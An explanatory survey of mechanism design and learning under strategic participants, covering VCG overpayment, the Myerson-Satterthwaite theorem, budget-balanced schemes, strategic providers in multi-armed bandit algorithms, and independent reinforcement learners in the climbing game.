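The proof is a counting argument about two separate routes with ten links each. Every link costs £1, except for one on each route that costs £3 more. There are 100 ways to choose the two expensive links, and the rule must reject one route each time. Each of the 20 links is therefore the expensive link on the rejected route an average of five times. So at least one link, say on route Q, has this property: when it is the expensive link, the rule rejects Q for at least five of the ten possible expensive links on route P.

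If that link stays expensive and the extra £3 is removed from P, P still wins, since it has only become cheaper. Each of five links in P could alone have reported £4 instead of £1 and still won, so the rule must pay each of them at least £4 or they would have a reason to exaggerate. The total is at least 5 × 4 + 5 × 1 = £25 for a route that costs £10, when the alternative costs £13. VCG would pay £40.

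These are worst cases, and they depend on the links being complements. Archer contrasts them with a result by Bikhchandani and colleagues about buying enough links to connect every point in a network. In that problem, an agency using VCG never pays more than the cost of the cheapest second network it could build from the remaining links. The agency can replace any link that drops out with a single other link, whereas a company that leaves a route can make all the other links on it useless.

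A buyer who knows how likely each cost is can also pay less on average, even without knowing any particular company's cost. Elkind and colleagues worked out the rule with the lowest average payment for such a buyer. For several natural patterns of costs, a buyer using VCG pays about √n times the true cost of a route with n links, while under the best rule the payment exceeds the true cost by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. Even the best rule overpays by at least a constant factor. Later work compared rules on individual networks instead of across all possible ones. *Beyond VCG* found that VCG can be far from the best rule on a given network, and *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover* credits it with a route-buying rule whose overpayment is always within a constant factor of the best possible.

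### Learning a cost from the supplier's own reports

The agency could try to save money by running VCG once and then treating the reported costs as known. Suppose it pays A, B and C under VCG in the first year, and from then on pays A the cost that A reported in the first year.

If A honestly reports £1, it receives £4 in the first year and £1 in each later year, so it makes a profit of £3 in the first year and nothing after that. If it reports £3.90, it still receives £4 in the first year, because its own report doesn't affect that payment, and then £3.90 in each later year. Its profit over five years is 3 + 4 × 2.90 = £14.60 instead of £3. VCG normally gives A no reason to lie, but A also loses nothing by overstating its cost if the report stays below the threshold. A therefore has a good reason to inflate its report once the report affects later pay.

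The agency might not notice A's lie, because it reduces what the other companies get. B and C each receive 6 − 3.90 − 1 = £1.10 instead of £4, so the agency's bill in later years is £6.10, less than the £9 it expected. But the lie can make the agency choose the wrong route later. If the price of the direct line falls to £5, the agency will switch to it, because it believes that the three links cost £5.90. It will then use £5 of resources for a job that could be done with £3.

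Archer says that the thesis treats each auction as happening only once. The model leaves out, for example, that bidders for US Treasury bills know they can try again next week if they lose this week. The proof that A should be honest therefore doesn't cover an agency that remembers A's answer. Suppliers have the same temptation to lie to an algorithm that learns about them from experience.

The agency can't rely on detecting a lie about costs. In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks with Self-interested Agents*, Zhong and Angeli (2025) study computers that jointly search for the decision with the lowest total cost, each using its own private cost function. Other researchers had designed filters to remove suspicious messages, but it is hard to detect a participant that follows the procedure using a false cost function. Zhong and Angeli therefore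 use a version of VCG, in which each participant pays for the extra cost that its presence imposes on the others.

To treat A's cost as known, the agency needs evidence A can't influence, such as the agency's own cost of running a similar link. An audit would also work if A couldn't falsify its accounts.

### One buyer and one seller

A similar problem arises when one seller trades with one buyer. The seller owns an object worth c to her and v to the buyer. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. Trade is efficient if it happens whenever v is greater than c. That is the case half the time, and v then exceeds c by 1/3 on average, so efficient trade creates an average gain of 1/6.

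If the organiser of the trade knows the seller's cost, c, it can set the price at c. The buyer accepts whenever the object is worth more than c to him. Trade is efficient, the seller doesn't lose, and nobody needs a subsidy.

If the buyer and seller are both strategic, VCG charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.7 and the organiser loses 0.3, which is the entire gain from the trade. The same happens in every trade, so the organiser loses 1/6 on average.

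No other efficient rule can lose less if people take part voluntarily. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains why. Under an efficient rule, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + d, could pretend that his value is v and gain about d × v more than a buyer whose value really is v. An honest report must earn him at least as much, so the buyer's expected gain must rise with his value at the rate v. It therefore reaches v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller also needs 1/6, so together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6.

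Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a more general result, which has these conditions:

- There is one buyer, one seller and one object that they can't divide.
- Each knows their own value but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Each value comes from a range in which every value is possible, and the two ranges overlap.
- Neither person minds risk, and the value of the object to them doesn't depend on how much money they have.

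Under these conditions, no rule can, without an outside subsidy, both make trade happen exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does and leave neither person expecting a loss once they know their own value. The theorem covers rules under which people report their values. It also covers every bargaining game, including haggling, because an organiser could ask people for their true values, play the game for them as they would have played it, including any lies, and get the same result.

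An organiser can have any two of these three things. VCG does not balance the budget. A mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet is efficient and needs no subsidy, but some people who know their own value would expect to lose by taking part. The third option is to miss some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best rule of this kind allows trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

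A simple game achieves this. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.7, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers 0.55, and they trade. If v is 0.6, the buyer offers only about 0.48, and they miss a trade that would have created a gain of 0.2.

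An organiser who wrongly treats the seller as honest does worse. Suppose it sets the price at whatever cost the seller reports. If her cost is c and she reports r, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − r, so her expected profit is (r − c)(1 − r). She maximises this by reporting a cost halfway between c and 1. A seller with a cost of 0.4 therefore reports 0.7, and a buyer who values the object between 0.4 and 0.7 doesn't buy it.

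| | Trade happens when | Average gain from trade | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser knows the seller's cost | v > c | 0.167 | 0 |
| Both strategic, VCG | v > c | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Both strategic, best rule without a subsidy | v > c + 1/4 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Seller wrongly treated as honest | v > (1 + c)/2 | 0.125 | 0 |

Conversely, if the organiser uses VCG when it could have found out the seller's cost, it unnecessarily spends 0.167 per attempted trade.

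The theorem can fail when its conditions don't hold. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others. But if every value in between has even a small probability, no rule is fully efficient. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* finds an efficient mechanism for a setting in which the object's value does depend on how much money people have. The mechanism uses a lottery to decide who gets the object when the two values are nearly equal. The textbook chapter adds that the loss per person approaches zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Recent research on small numbers of traders includes *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026), which studies negotiations over several assets at once, such as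 a portfolio of patents.

### Ignoring one participant's report

VCG can also collect too much money. Faltings (2006), in *Budget Balance in Social Choice*, imagines an airport with two take-off slots and four airlines that value a slot at 10, 8, 3 and 1. VCG gives the slots to the first two airlines and charges each of them 3, the highest value among the airlines that missed out. The two airlines value their slots at 18 in total, but they pay 6 of that to someone else.

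If the airport, the obvious recipient, keeps the revenue, it can gain by closing a runway. With only one slot left, the highest bidder pays 8, more than the airport earned from two slots. Paying the airport therefore makes it a strategic contributor, even though it doesn't bid and might seem to be part of the environment. Sharing the money equally among the airlines wouldn't work either, because each could then increase its share by changing its bid.

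*A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice* (Faltings, 2005) proposes choosing one participant without looking at the reports, leaving it out of the decision, and giving it the others' payments. At the airport, this has four possible results.

| Airline left out | Airlines that get slots | Value of the slots | Paid to the airline left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values a slot at 10 | 8 and 3 | 11 | 2 |
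| Values a slot at 8 | 10 and 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Values a slot at 3 | 10 and 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Values a slot at 1 | 10 and 8 | 18 | 6 |

The airline that is left out has no reason to lie, because its report can't change the decision or the payment. The others are in an ordinary VCG auction and they get none of the money back, so they have no reason to lie either. If the airport chooses at random, the slots are worth 15 on average, and the airlines keep all of that value. That is less than the maximum of 18, but more than the 12 they would keep under VCG.

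Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues proved in *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms* that with n participants the scheme achieves, on average, at least (n − 1)/n of the highest possible total, as long as no outcome has a negative value for anyone. When one participant is left out, the others choose what is best for them as a group, so together they do at least as well as under the best decision for everyone. Each person is left out one time in n, so on average this comparison omits only 1/n of that person's value. With four airlines, the guarantee is 3/4 of 18, or 13.5.

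The advantage over VCG can be much larger when a group is deciding whether to pay for something they would all use, such as a bridge. Guo and colleagues report that VCG then guarantees only 1/n of the best total for a group of n people. For ten people, VCG guarantees 10%, while leaving one person out guarantees 90%.

If a national scheme left the same airline out at every airport, that airline would have no slots, so Faltings suggests leaving out different airlines in different parts of a large problem. The scheme also doesn't solve the problem of a single buyer and a single seller, because Guo and colleagues' guarantee assumes at least three participants.

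Another method keeps everyone in the decision and returns only part of the money. Faltings illustrates Cavallo's version, from *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, with four bidders who value one item at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The winner pays 8. Each bidder then gets back a quarter of the second-highest value among the other three, or 1.25 for each of the top two bidders and 2 for each of the others. The item always goes to the bidder who values it most, and the group gets back 6.5 of the 8, but the other 1.5 is lost. Whether this is better than leaving someone out of the decision depends on whether the worse decisions that result would lose more value than the money lost here.

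If the airport knows one airline's value from a source the airline can't influence, it doesn't have to choose between these losses. Suppose the airport knows that a slot is worth 1 to the smallest airline. It can include that value in the decision without asking the airline to report it, and still give that airline the money. The slots go to the two airlines that value them most, the smallest airline receives the 6 they pay, and the group keeps all 18.

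### Relying on one honest participant

A designer who doesn't know anyone's private information may still believe that somebody will report it truthfully. Dutta and Sen (2012), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call a person with such information partially honest if she lies when she can gain by it but prefers to tell the truth when lying gains her nothing.

Suppose three couriers know which of their rounds is hardest, and the firm wants to pay most for that round. The firm acts on any answer that at least two of them give. If all three name the same wrong round, none can change the result alone, so the lie is an equilibrium. A partially honest courier would tell the truth instead, because doing so doesn't change her pay. The other two could still keep lying, so in Dutta and Sen's mechanism everyone also writes down a number and a preferred division of the pay. If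 no two answers match, whoever wrote the highest number gets their preferred division. Either liar could then gain by changing his answer and writing the highest number, so only the truth remains an equilibrium.

The designer needs at least three participants but doesn't need to know which is partially honest. The mechanism works for any goal under which an outcome is acceptable whenever all but one of the participants rank it first. Its main weakness is that it relies on a contest to write the highest number, which would be a strange way to settle a real dispute.

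Honest participants are also useful when each person has different information. Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources*, consider an agency that buys measurements from people who own sensors. The owners can save effort by measuring carelessly, and can lie about what they found. The agency doesn't know the true value, so it compares each owner's estimate with a measurement from someone else:

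payment = γ − β × (estimate − other measurement)²

Suppose the agency wants to know today's temperature, which varies with a variance of 1 around its usual level. Each reading has an error variance of 1 and costs the owner £1, and the agency wants one reading from each owner. Chen and colleagues' formulas give γ = 7 and β = 4. An owner who takes no reading and reports the usual temperature has an average squared gap of 2 and loses £1 on average. One reading reduces the gap to 1.5, so the average payment is £1, which covers the cost. A second reading would add only 67p to the payment. Each owner therefore does best to take one reading and report it honestly if the others do the same.

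But the owners would do much better if they all reported the usual temperature without measuring anything. Every gap would be zero, and each owner would collect £7 for no work. This is also an equilibrium, because no owner would gain by taking a reading if the others didn't.

One honest sensor removes this possibility, because the agency compares every owner's estimate with the honest measurement and no owner's payment depends on what the other strategic owners do. Chen and colleagues prove that each owner then does best by measuring as the agency wants and reporting honestly, whatever the others do, and that this is the only equilibrium. On average, the agency pays each owner only the cost of the work.

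Unlike Dutta and Sen's designer, the agency has to know which sensor is honest and how accurate it is. If it relies on a sensor whose owner always reports the usual temperature, the other owners will learn to do the same, and the agency will pay £7 each for estimates that contain no information. It can avoid this by installing one sensor of its own.

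## Learning algorithms that choose among strategic providers

A buyer who needs the same service every day can try each supplier and go back to the one that served them best, without asking any of them about costs. Many websites do this automatically, with algorithms that choose which shop, restaurant or video to show each visitor. The usual algorithms assume that each provider has a fixed average quality. But a provider that knows how the algorithm chooses may change what it offers.

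### Bandits and regret

The standard model of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with different, unknown average payouts. In each of T rounds, she pulls one arm and sees only that arm's payout. She has to balance trying machines she knows little about against playing the one that has paid best so far.

*Regret* is the amount she loses by not knowing the best machine from the start:

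regret = total from the best single option − total actually received

Suppose a website sends each visitor to one of two shops and earns an average commission of 70p per visitor from shop A and 50p from shop B. If it sends 100 of its first 1,000 visitors to B, its expected regret is 100 × 20p = £20. An algorithm has low regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round approaches zero.

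The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) method achieves this by giving each option the benefit of the doubt. After t rounds, it gives an option that it has picked n times the score

average so far + √(2 ln t / n)

and picks the option with the highest score. The second term is large for an option with few picks and shrinks as the algorithm learns more about it. Suppose that after 100 visitors, A has had 80 and paid 70p on average, while B has had 20 and paid 50p. A scores 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04 and B scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next visitor goes to B. If B keeps paying 50p on average, its score falls below A's after about a dozen more visitors. When each option's payouts come from an unchanging distribution, the regret of UCB grows only in proportion to the logarithm of T.

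Other algorithms, such as EXP3, don't need that assumption. They choose partly at random and have low regret even if an adversary sets the payouts. One might expect this to protect the website from selfish shops, since a selfish shop should be no worse than an adversary.

### Providers who keep part of the reward

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that a learning algorithm guaranteed to do well when an adversary sets the rewards can still earn a buyer very little when providers are strategic. In the paper's model, the chosen provider earns a private amount, passes on as much of it as it likes to the buyer and keeps the rest. The buyer sees only what it receives.

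Say shop A earns £1 from each visitor, shop B earns 80p, and the website uses EXP3. If the shops compete, A pays the website a commission of slightly more than 80p per visitor, which B can't match, and gets almost all the visitors. A keeps about 20p per visitor, B gets nothing and the website gets about 80p. But if neither shop pays commission, EXP3 sends each of them about half the visitors. A then makes an average of about 50p per visitor to the website and B makes about 40p, so both shops are better off than if they competed, and the website gets nothing.

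Regret compares the website's income with what the best single shop would have paid. Neither shop was paying anything, so EXP3's regret is zero, and by that measure it hasn't failed. But regret is calculated with the shops' payments taken as given, and the shops might have paid more if the website had chosen differently.

Either shop could still try to win all the visitors by paying a penny, but neither would. In the simplest version of the proof, both shops earn £1 per visitor and can see each other's payments.

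1. Each shop pays nothing as long as the other has never paid anything.
2. If one shop ever pays, the other hands over its full £1 for every visitor it gets from then on.
3. A low-regret algorithm must then collect nearly £1 per visitor, because it could have had £1 every time from the second shop.
4. Whatever the first shop keeps from then on adds to the website's regret, which the algorithm limits to some amount δ. Breaking the truce therefore gains that shop at most δ + £1 in total.

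Since δ is small compared with the number of visitors, the truce is an *approximate equilibrium*, in which no provider can gain more than a negligible amount per round by changing only its own behaviour. The algorithm's guarantee makes the punishment effective.

The shops don't need to see each other's payments, as long as each sees which shop the website picks and knows the algorithm well enough to work out its next choice. A shop that has had fewer visitors, and is less likely to get the next one, offers a tiny commission. Otherwise it offers nothing. A low-regret algorithm must respond to even tiny differences in commission before long, so the shops' shares of visitors stay nearly equal. If a shop still falls far behind, it starts paying the website everything it earns. With a million visitors (T) and a regret limit (δ) of £4,000, the tiny commission is √(δ/T), or about 6p. The website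 then almost certainly earns at most about £63,000, whereas competing shops would have paid it about £800,000. As the number of visitors grows, its income per visitor approaches zero.

An equal split stops being attractive when there are many providers or one is much better than the rest. With K shops, A gets 1/K of the visitors under an equal truce. If it competed instead, it could win all of them and keep its lead over the second-best shop on each visitor. If that lead is 20p, an equal truce can include up to five shops. Two shops can always find a suitable split, because it can be unequal. If B earned only 30p, A could make 70p per visitor by competing and 50p from an equal split, but 77p from a truce that gave it 77% of the visitors.

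Braverman and colleagues don't claim that providers will always find such a truce, and they leave open whether the same algorithms also have equilibria in which the buyer does well. They argue that the designer has to make use of the providers' self-interest rather than treat them as enemies. A stricter measure, policy regret, accounts for how opponents would have reacted to different choices, but they cite a proof that no bandit algorithm can keep it low against every adaptive opponent.

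### Charging the second-best price

Their alternative is an auction in which providers bid through what they hand over. It works as follows for the two shops.

1. The website sends each shop one visitor and asks it to pay what it earns from an average visitor.
2. It tells the shop that paid more what the other one paid, sends it nearly all the remaining visitors and charges it that amount for each. If the shop ever pays anything else, the website stops sending it these visitors. If it pays correctly to the end, it gets one visitor free, and the losing shop also gets one.
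3. The website rewards the shops for their first payments with a few more free visitors. A shop that paid w gets u + ln w of them on average, where the constant u is large enough for every honest shop to get at least one.

The winner's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays, as in the VCG mechanism. The free visitors in the last step give the shops a reason to bid honestly. A shop that earns μ per visitor and gives up w in the first step gains μ × ln w in the last, so its net gain is greatest when w = μ. If B, which earns 80p, paid £1 in the first step instead of 80p, it would lose another 20p and gain free visitors worth only 18p. If it paid 60p, it would save 20p but lose free visitors worth 23p.

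The website ends up with about 80p per visitor, the second-highest average. Braverman and colleagues prove that if a mechanism gives each provider a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it cannot also guarantee the website any fixed share of the gap between the best and second-best averages.

Some shops may hand over everything they earn, and the website may not know which ones. Braverman and colleagues call these shops non-strategic. The first version of the auction can wrongly dismiss a non-strategic shop because the shop's earnings vary. For example, the shop might hand over £1 from its first visitor and nothing from its second.

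The mixed version therefore uses averages. The website tests each shop on T^(2/3) visitors, then requires the winner only to keep its average payment within a margin of the runner-up's. A non-strategic winner hands over everything, so its average almost certainly stays high enough. A strategic winner pays only enough to keep its place. The rule works for both, so the website doesn't have to tell them apart. In the long run, it gets at least the second-highest average among the strategic shops or the highest among the non-strategic ones, whichever is greater. If two strategic shops earn £1 and 60p and a non-strategic one earns 90p, the website gets about 90p per visitor, because the best shop has to match what the non-strategic one pays.

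A non-strategic shop would also break a truce under an ordinary low-regret algorithm. If one shop always hands over 90p on average, the algorithm must collect nearly that much, whatever the other shops agree. Similarly, the honest sensor kept the other sensor owners honest.

These guarantees are useful only over very long periods. The margin in the mixed auction is 8 × ln(KT) / T^(1/3) for K shops and T visitors. With two shops and a million visitors, that is £1.16, more than either shop earns, so the guarantee is useless. With a billion visitors, the margin is 17p.

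### Honest mistakes and hidden sales

An auction that dismisses providers for one bad result can fail even if everyone is honest. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) gives an example in which honest workers bid truthfully but occasionally do worse work than the auction requires. If each job has a 1% chance of going wrong, a worker has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 jobs without a bad result. The auction soon dismisses all its top bidders and earns almost nothing from the remaining rounds.

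Esmaeili and colleagues prefer to keep UCB. In their model, workers want as many jobs as possible but dislike effort, and can do each job worse or better than they naturally would. At least one worker is honest, meaning it never does worse than it naturally would. No worker can see who else gets jobs, which rules out the truces that Braverman and colleagues describe. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that, in the long run, UCB earns at least as much per job on average as the best honest worker would naturally deliver, however the other workers behave.

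UCB can also lead workers to do better work. If everyone knows the highest achievable standard, such as a five-star rating on Uber, and at least two workers can reach it, there is an equilibrium in which those workers always do. With enough such workers, the platform earns nearly as much per job in every other equilibrium. If the highest standard is 1 and these workers naturally average 0.8, three are enough. If nobody knows the highest standard, the platform can find it by taking bids before running UCB. In equilibrium, the platform then gets the second-highest standard that any worker can reach.

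Algorithms that test every worker and then commit permanently to the best one don't offer this protection. A worker can do well during the test and badly afterwards, much as the dispatcher could work differently if she knew a trial would determine her bonus.

Providers may also be unable to fake good results. Braverman and colleagues' auction lets a shop pay more than it has just earned, but *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) considers cases in which it can't. For example, an online shop can conceal a sale from the website but can't invent one. Under this restriction, the auction's regret relative to the second-best average grows in proportion to T^(2/3).

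They reduce the regret by letting the results determine how long the test lasts. The website sends visitors to the remaining shops in turn and drops any shop whose average is clearly below the leader's. A shop that hides sales therefore loses visitors sooner, so the website can pay smaller bonuses for honesty. In the original auction, every shop knows in advance how many test visitors it will get, so the bonus has to grow with the length of the test.

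Once one shop is left, it must keep reporting roughly what the runner-up reported, or more. At the end, the website refunds the difference between the two shops' reports. If the shops earn £1 and 80p, A hands over the full £1 and gets back about 20p per visitor. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that reporting everything is each shop's best strategy, whatever the others do. The regret, including the bonuses, grows in proportion to log T divided by the gap between the shops. For a gap of 20p and a million visitors, that is about 70, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3), ignoring constants.

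### Providers who exaggerate

Providers can also influence an algorithm by how they describe what they offer. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, study providers who choose a headline or picture, and with it the probability s that a user clicks on their item. The item's average value after a click, μ, is fixed. Each provider wants as many clicks as possible. The platform also wants clicks, but it loses out when the click rate doesn't match the value:

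platform's gain = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

Kleine Buening and colleagues set λ to 5 in their simulations, which makes the platform's preferred click rate 1.1 times the item's value, μ. For an item with a value of 0.75, the preferred rate is 0.825, at which the platform gains 0.59 per recommendation. If the provider exaggerates so much that everyone clicks, the platform gains only 0.44.

More information about the items wouldn't solve this. If the platform knew every item's true value and always recommended the best one, that item's provider could exaggerate without losing any recommendations. If the platform also knew the click rates, it could recommend whichever item gave it the largest gain. Close competition would then limit the exaggeration but not end it, because the best provider would exaggerate until the platform was only just better off with it than with the runner-up. If the runner-up's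 value were 0.725, the best provider's click rate would be about 0.91, and the platform would lose 0.04 per recommendation.

The researchers' algorithm, UCB-S, adds a threat of removal. It chooses the item with the highest optimistic estimate of value *after* a click, so a high click rate alone earns no preference. It calculates a range of plausible figures for each item's click rate and value, and these ranges narrow as it collects data. It removes an item if even the lowest plausible click rate is higher than any plausible value would justify, or if the click rate is clearly too low. If it has removed every item, it picks among them at random. A provider that chooses exactly the preferred rate has at most a 1 in T² chance of being removed by mistake.

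The threat of removal has the strongest effect on the best provider, which expects the most recommendations and so has the most to lose. Those recommendations also give the algorithm the most data for detecting exaggeration. The algorithm rarely recommends weaker providers, so they can exaggerate more before it has enough evidence to remove them, but their exaggeration does little harm for the same reason.

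Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated four providers with values of 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675, all starting with a click rate of 1. The algorithm made 50,000 recommendations in each of 20 epochs. After each epoch, every provider used gradient ascent, adjusting its click rate slightly in whichever direction would bring it more clicks. The researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

Under standard UCB, all four click rates stayed close to 1 and regret stayed large in every epoch. Under UCB-S, the best provider's click rate settled close to the preferred 0.825. The other providers stayed above their preferred rates, and the gap was larger for lower-value providers. UCB-S had more regret than UCB at first, but substantially less once the providers had adapted.

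UCB-S's poor start follows from the formula. When every click rate is 1, recommending only the best item falls 0.15 short of the ideal per recommendation. UCB-S soon removes all four items and starts choosing at random, which falls 0.30 short. A platform that compared the two algorithms for only one epoch would have chosen the one that does worse in the long run.

### Providers who enter copies of themselves

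A provider with a mediocre item can also get more attention by entering it many times. UCB tries every option once before it compares averages, so a provider with 1,000 copies of one video gets at least 1,000 recommendations. After that, UCB still adds a separate bonus to each copy's average to account for uncertainty.

Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) prove in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* that under a standard version of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, every provider gains by adding copies, whatever its quality and whatever the others do. If everyone does this, the algorithm can spend most of its time trying inferior copies. In a million rounds, around 72,000 inferior entries could be enough to make regret proportional to the number of rounds.

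The platform could remove the incentive by choosing a *provider* at random each time and then one of its items. Copies wouldn't bring a provider any more recommendations, but weak providers would get as many as strong ones. If five providers' best items are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the platform would average at most 0.7 per round, 0.2 less than if it always recommended the best item.

Shin and colleagues' solution, Hierarchical UCB, uses UCB twice. It first chooses a provider by that provider's overall record, then chooses among the provider's items. The first step applies UCB's allowance for uncertainty to the provider as a whole, so 1,000 copies of an item get no more of it than one does. Copies also make it harder for the algorithm to find the provider's best item, which lowers the provider's earnings. A provider that knows its best item therefore earns the most by entering only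 that one, and if all providers do so, regret again grows only in proportion to log T.

Some providers may enter copies even when it doesn't help them. In simulations with the same five values, Hierarchical UCB performed well when only the weaker providers did this. It performed poorly when the two best providers also entered 10 copies of their best item and 100 of each of their two worse ones, because it didn't explore enough to find the good items. A more cautious version, which considers only a random sample of each provider's entries and explores more, found the best item. But it explores weak providers more than necessary when the best provider enters no copies, and the upper bound on its regret grows in proportion to √T × log T.

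Both versions require the platform to know who owns each entry. A provider that could register under many names would get the benefit of the doubt for each name, just as a company could collect more from VCG by splitting into three. Shin and colleagues argue that registering under many names is harder than copying an item, because a platform can ask for a bank account or a social security number.

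### Limited manipulation

Ordinary bandit algorithms can also perform well with strategic providers without any of these additions. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) considers providers that want to be chosen as often as possible and can make themselves look better, but only within a fixed budget. For example, a restaurant on a review site might offer discounts to get higher ratings.

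Under UCB, a restaurant does best to spend its whole budget on its first customer, whatever the other restaurants do. A budget of B raises its average by B/n after n customers, so spending it at once gives the restaurant an advantage from the start, though the advantage shrinks with each further customer. Suppose the restaurant has £1,000 to spend and its meals are worth 20p less than those at the best restaurant. Hiding the difference takes 20p per customer, so the money would cover about 5,000 customers. Feng and colleagues prove that the restaurant can get at most three times that many recommendations, plus three, as long as the budget is large enough to matter more than the algorithm's ordinary exploration. For meals worth between nothing and £1, the restaurant would get at most about 15,000 of a million recommendations, and the site would lose about £3,000.

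They prove similar limits for two other common algorithms, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. For all three algorithms, the loss grows in proportion to the providers' total budget, so it is negligible when that budget is small compared with the number of rounds.

Braverman and colleagues reach a much worse result mainly because their shops, which pay commission, want money and gain every pound they hold back. Feng and colleagues' restaurants want customers and gain nothing by giving the site less. Feng and colleagues also assume that total manipulation is limited and that the best provider never makes itself look worse. The truce between A and B breaks both assumptions, because both shops, including the best provider, hold back almost everything they earn from every visitor, and the total held back grows with the number of visitors.

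| | What providers want | What they can do | What the buyer or platform gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues | Money they keep | Hold back any amount | Almost nothing in the worst equilibrium of a low-regret algorithm; the second-best average from an auction |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Money they keep, plus bonuses | Hold back, but not overstate | The second-best average, with less regret |
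| Esmaeili and colleagues | Jobs, with little effort | Work worse or better, without seeing who else gets jobs | At least the best honest worker's average from UCB |
| Feng and colleagues | To be chosen | Inflate results within a budget | Nearly the best average from UCB |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Clicks | Exaggerate in descriptions | Nearly the best possible gain from UCB-S |
| Shin and colleagues | A share of the rewards | Enter copies | Nearly the best average from Hierarchical UCB |

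A platform therefore has to know what its providers gain from being chosen before it can tell whether standard UCB is good enough. It may also have to consider what information it asks them for. *MESHA* (2026) studies a hiring platform that must find the best candidate with a limited number of tests. The leading methods use candidates' self-descriptions to decide whom to test next, so a candidate can influence the testing by misreporting, and the platform may fail to find the best one. The choosers can be strategic too. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) finds that a designer can get self-interested choosers to explore for one another's benefit just by controlling what information they receive.

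Evidence from real platforms is mostly indirect. Kleine Buening and colleagues show misleading headlines and pictures from Bing News, Airbnb, YouTube and Facebook Marketplace, and Shin and colleagues cite YouTube's and Google AdSense's policies on duplicated content. Feng and colleagues mention field experiments in which users gave higher ratings when they received a reward for trying something. These examples show that people exaggerate, copy and inflate ratings, but not how much of this a different algorithm would prevent. A platform could find out by changing the algorithm for a random selection of markets, as the delivery firm did with its bonus, and giving providers time to adapt.

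## Reinforcement learners that treat each other as environment

A bandit algorithm may face providers who know how it works and plan around it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called *agents*, learn by trial and error at the same time. None of them starts with a plan for the others, but each one's behaviour keeps changing as it learns. Whoever trains the agents must decide whether each one should learn about the others or treat them as part of its environment.

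### Independent learning

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared the two options. An *independent learner* keeps one estimate for each of its own actions. When an action brings a reward, the agent moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (reward − old estimate)

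If the old estimate is 4, the reward is 10 and the learning rate λ is 0.1, the new estimate is 4.6. The other agents' actions don't appear in the formula. A *joint-action learner* observes the other agents' actions. It keeps an estimate for every combination of actions and a record of how often each other agent has chosen each action.

An independent learner's estimates settle at the true averages if its surroundings don't change, it keeps trying every action, and λ falls slowly enough. A second learner makes the surroundings non-stationary, which removes this guarantee. If warehouse robot A finds the left corridor empty for a week, it gives that corridor a high estimate. That estimate becomes out of date once robot B learns to use the corridor too and gets in A's way.

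Claus and Boutilier consider independent learning appropriate for an agent that doesn't know the others exist, can't identify their actions, or has no reason to believe they are acting strategically. Two robots in training rarely meet the last condition, because each acts strategically even if neither is trying to exploit the other.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier used a small game to show what agents can lose by learning independently. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions, here called top, middle and bottom, without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff.

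| | A: top | A: middle | A: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: top | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B: middle | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B: bottom | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, but an agent that chooses top while its partner chooses middle brings them both −30. At the start of training, both agents try actions at random, so A's average payoffs are:

- top: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3
- middle: (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.7
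- bottom: (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.7

B's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore start to favour bottom, which gives 5 when both play it. While A plays bottom, B can get 6 by playing middle, so B switches. A then switches too, because both playing middle gives 7. They stay there because either agent would get less by switching alone.

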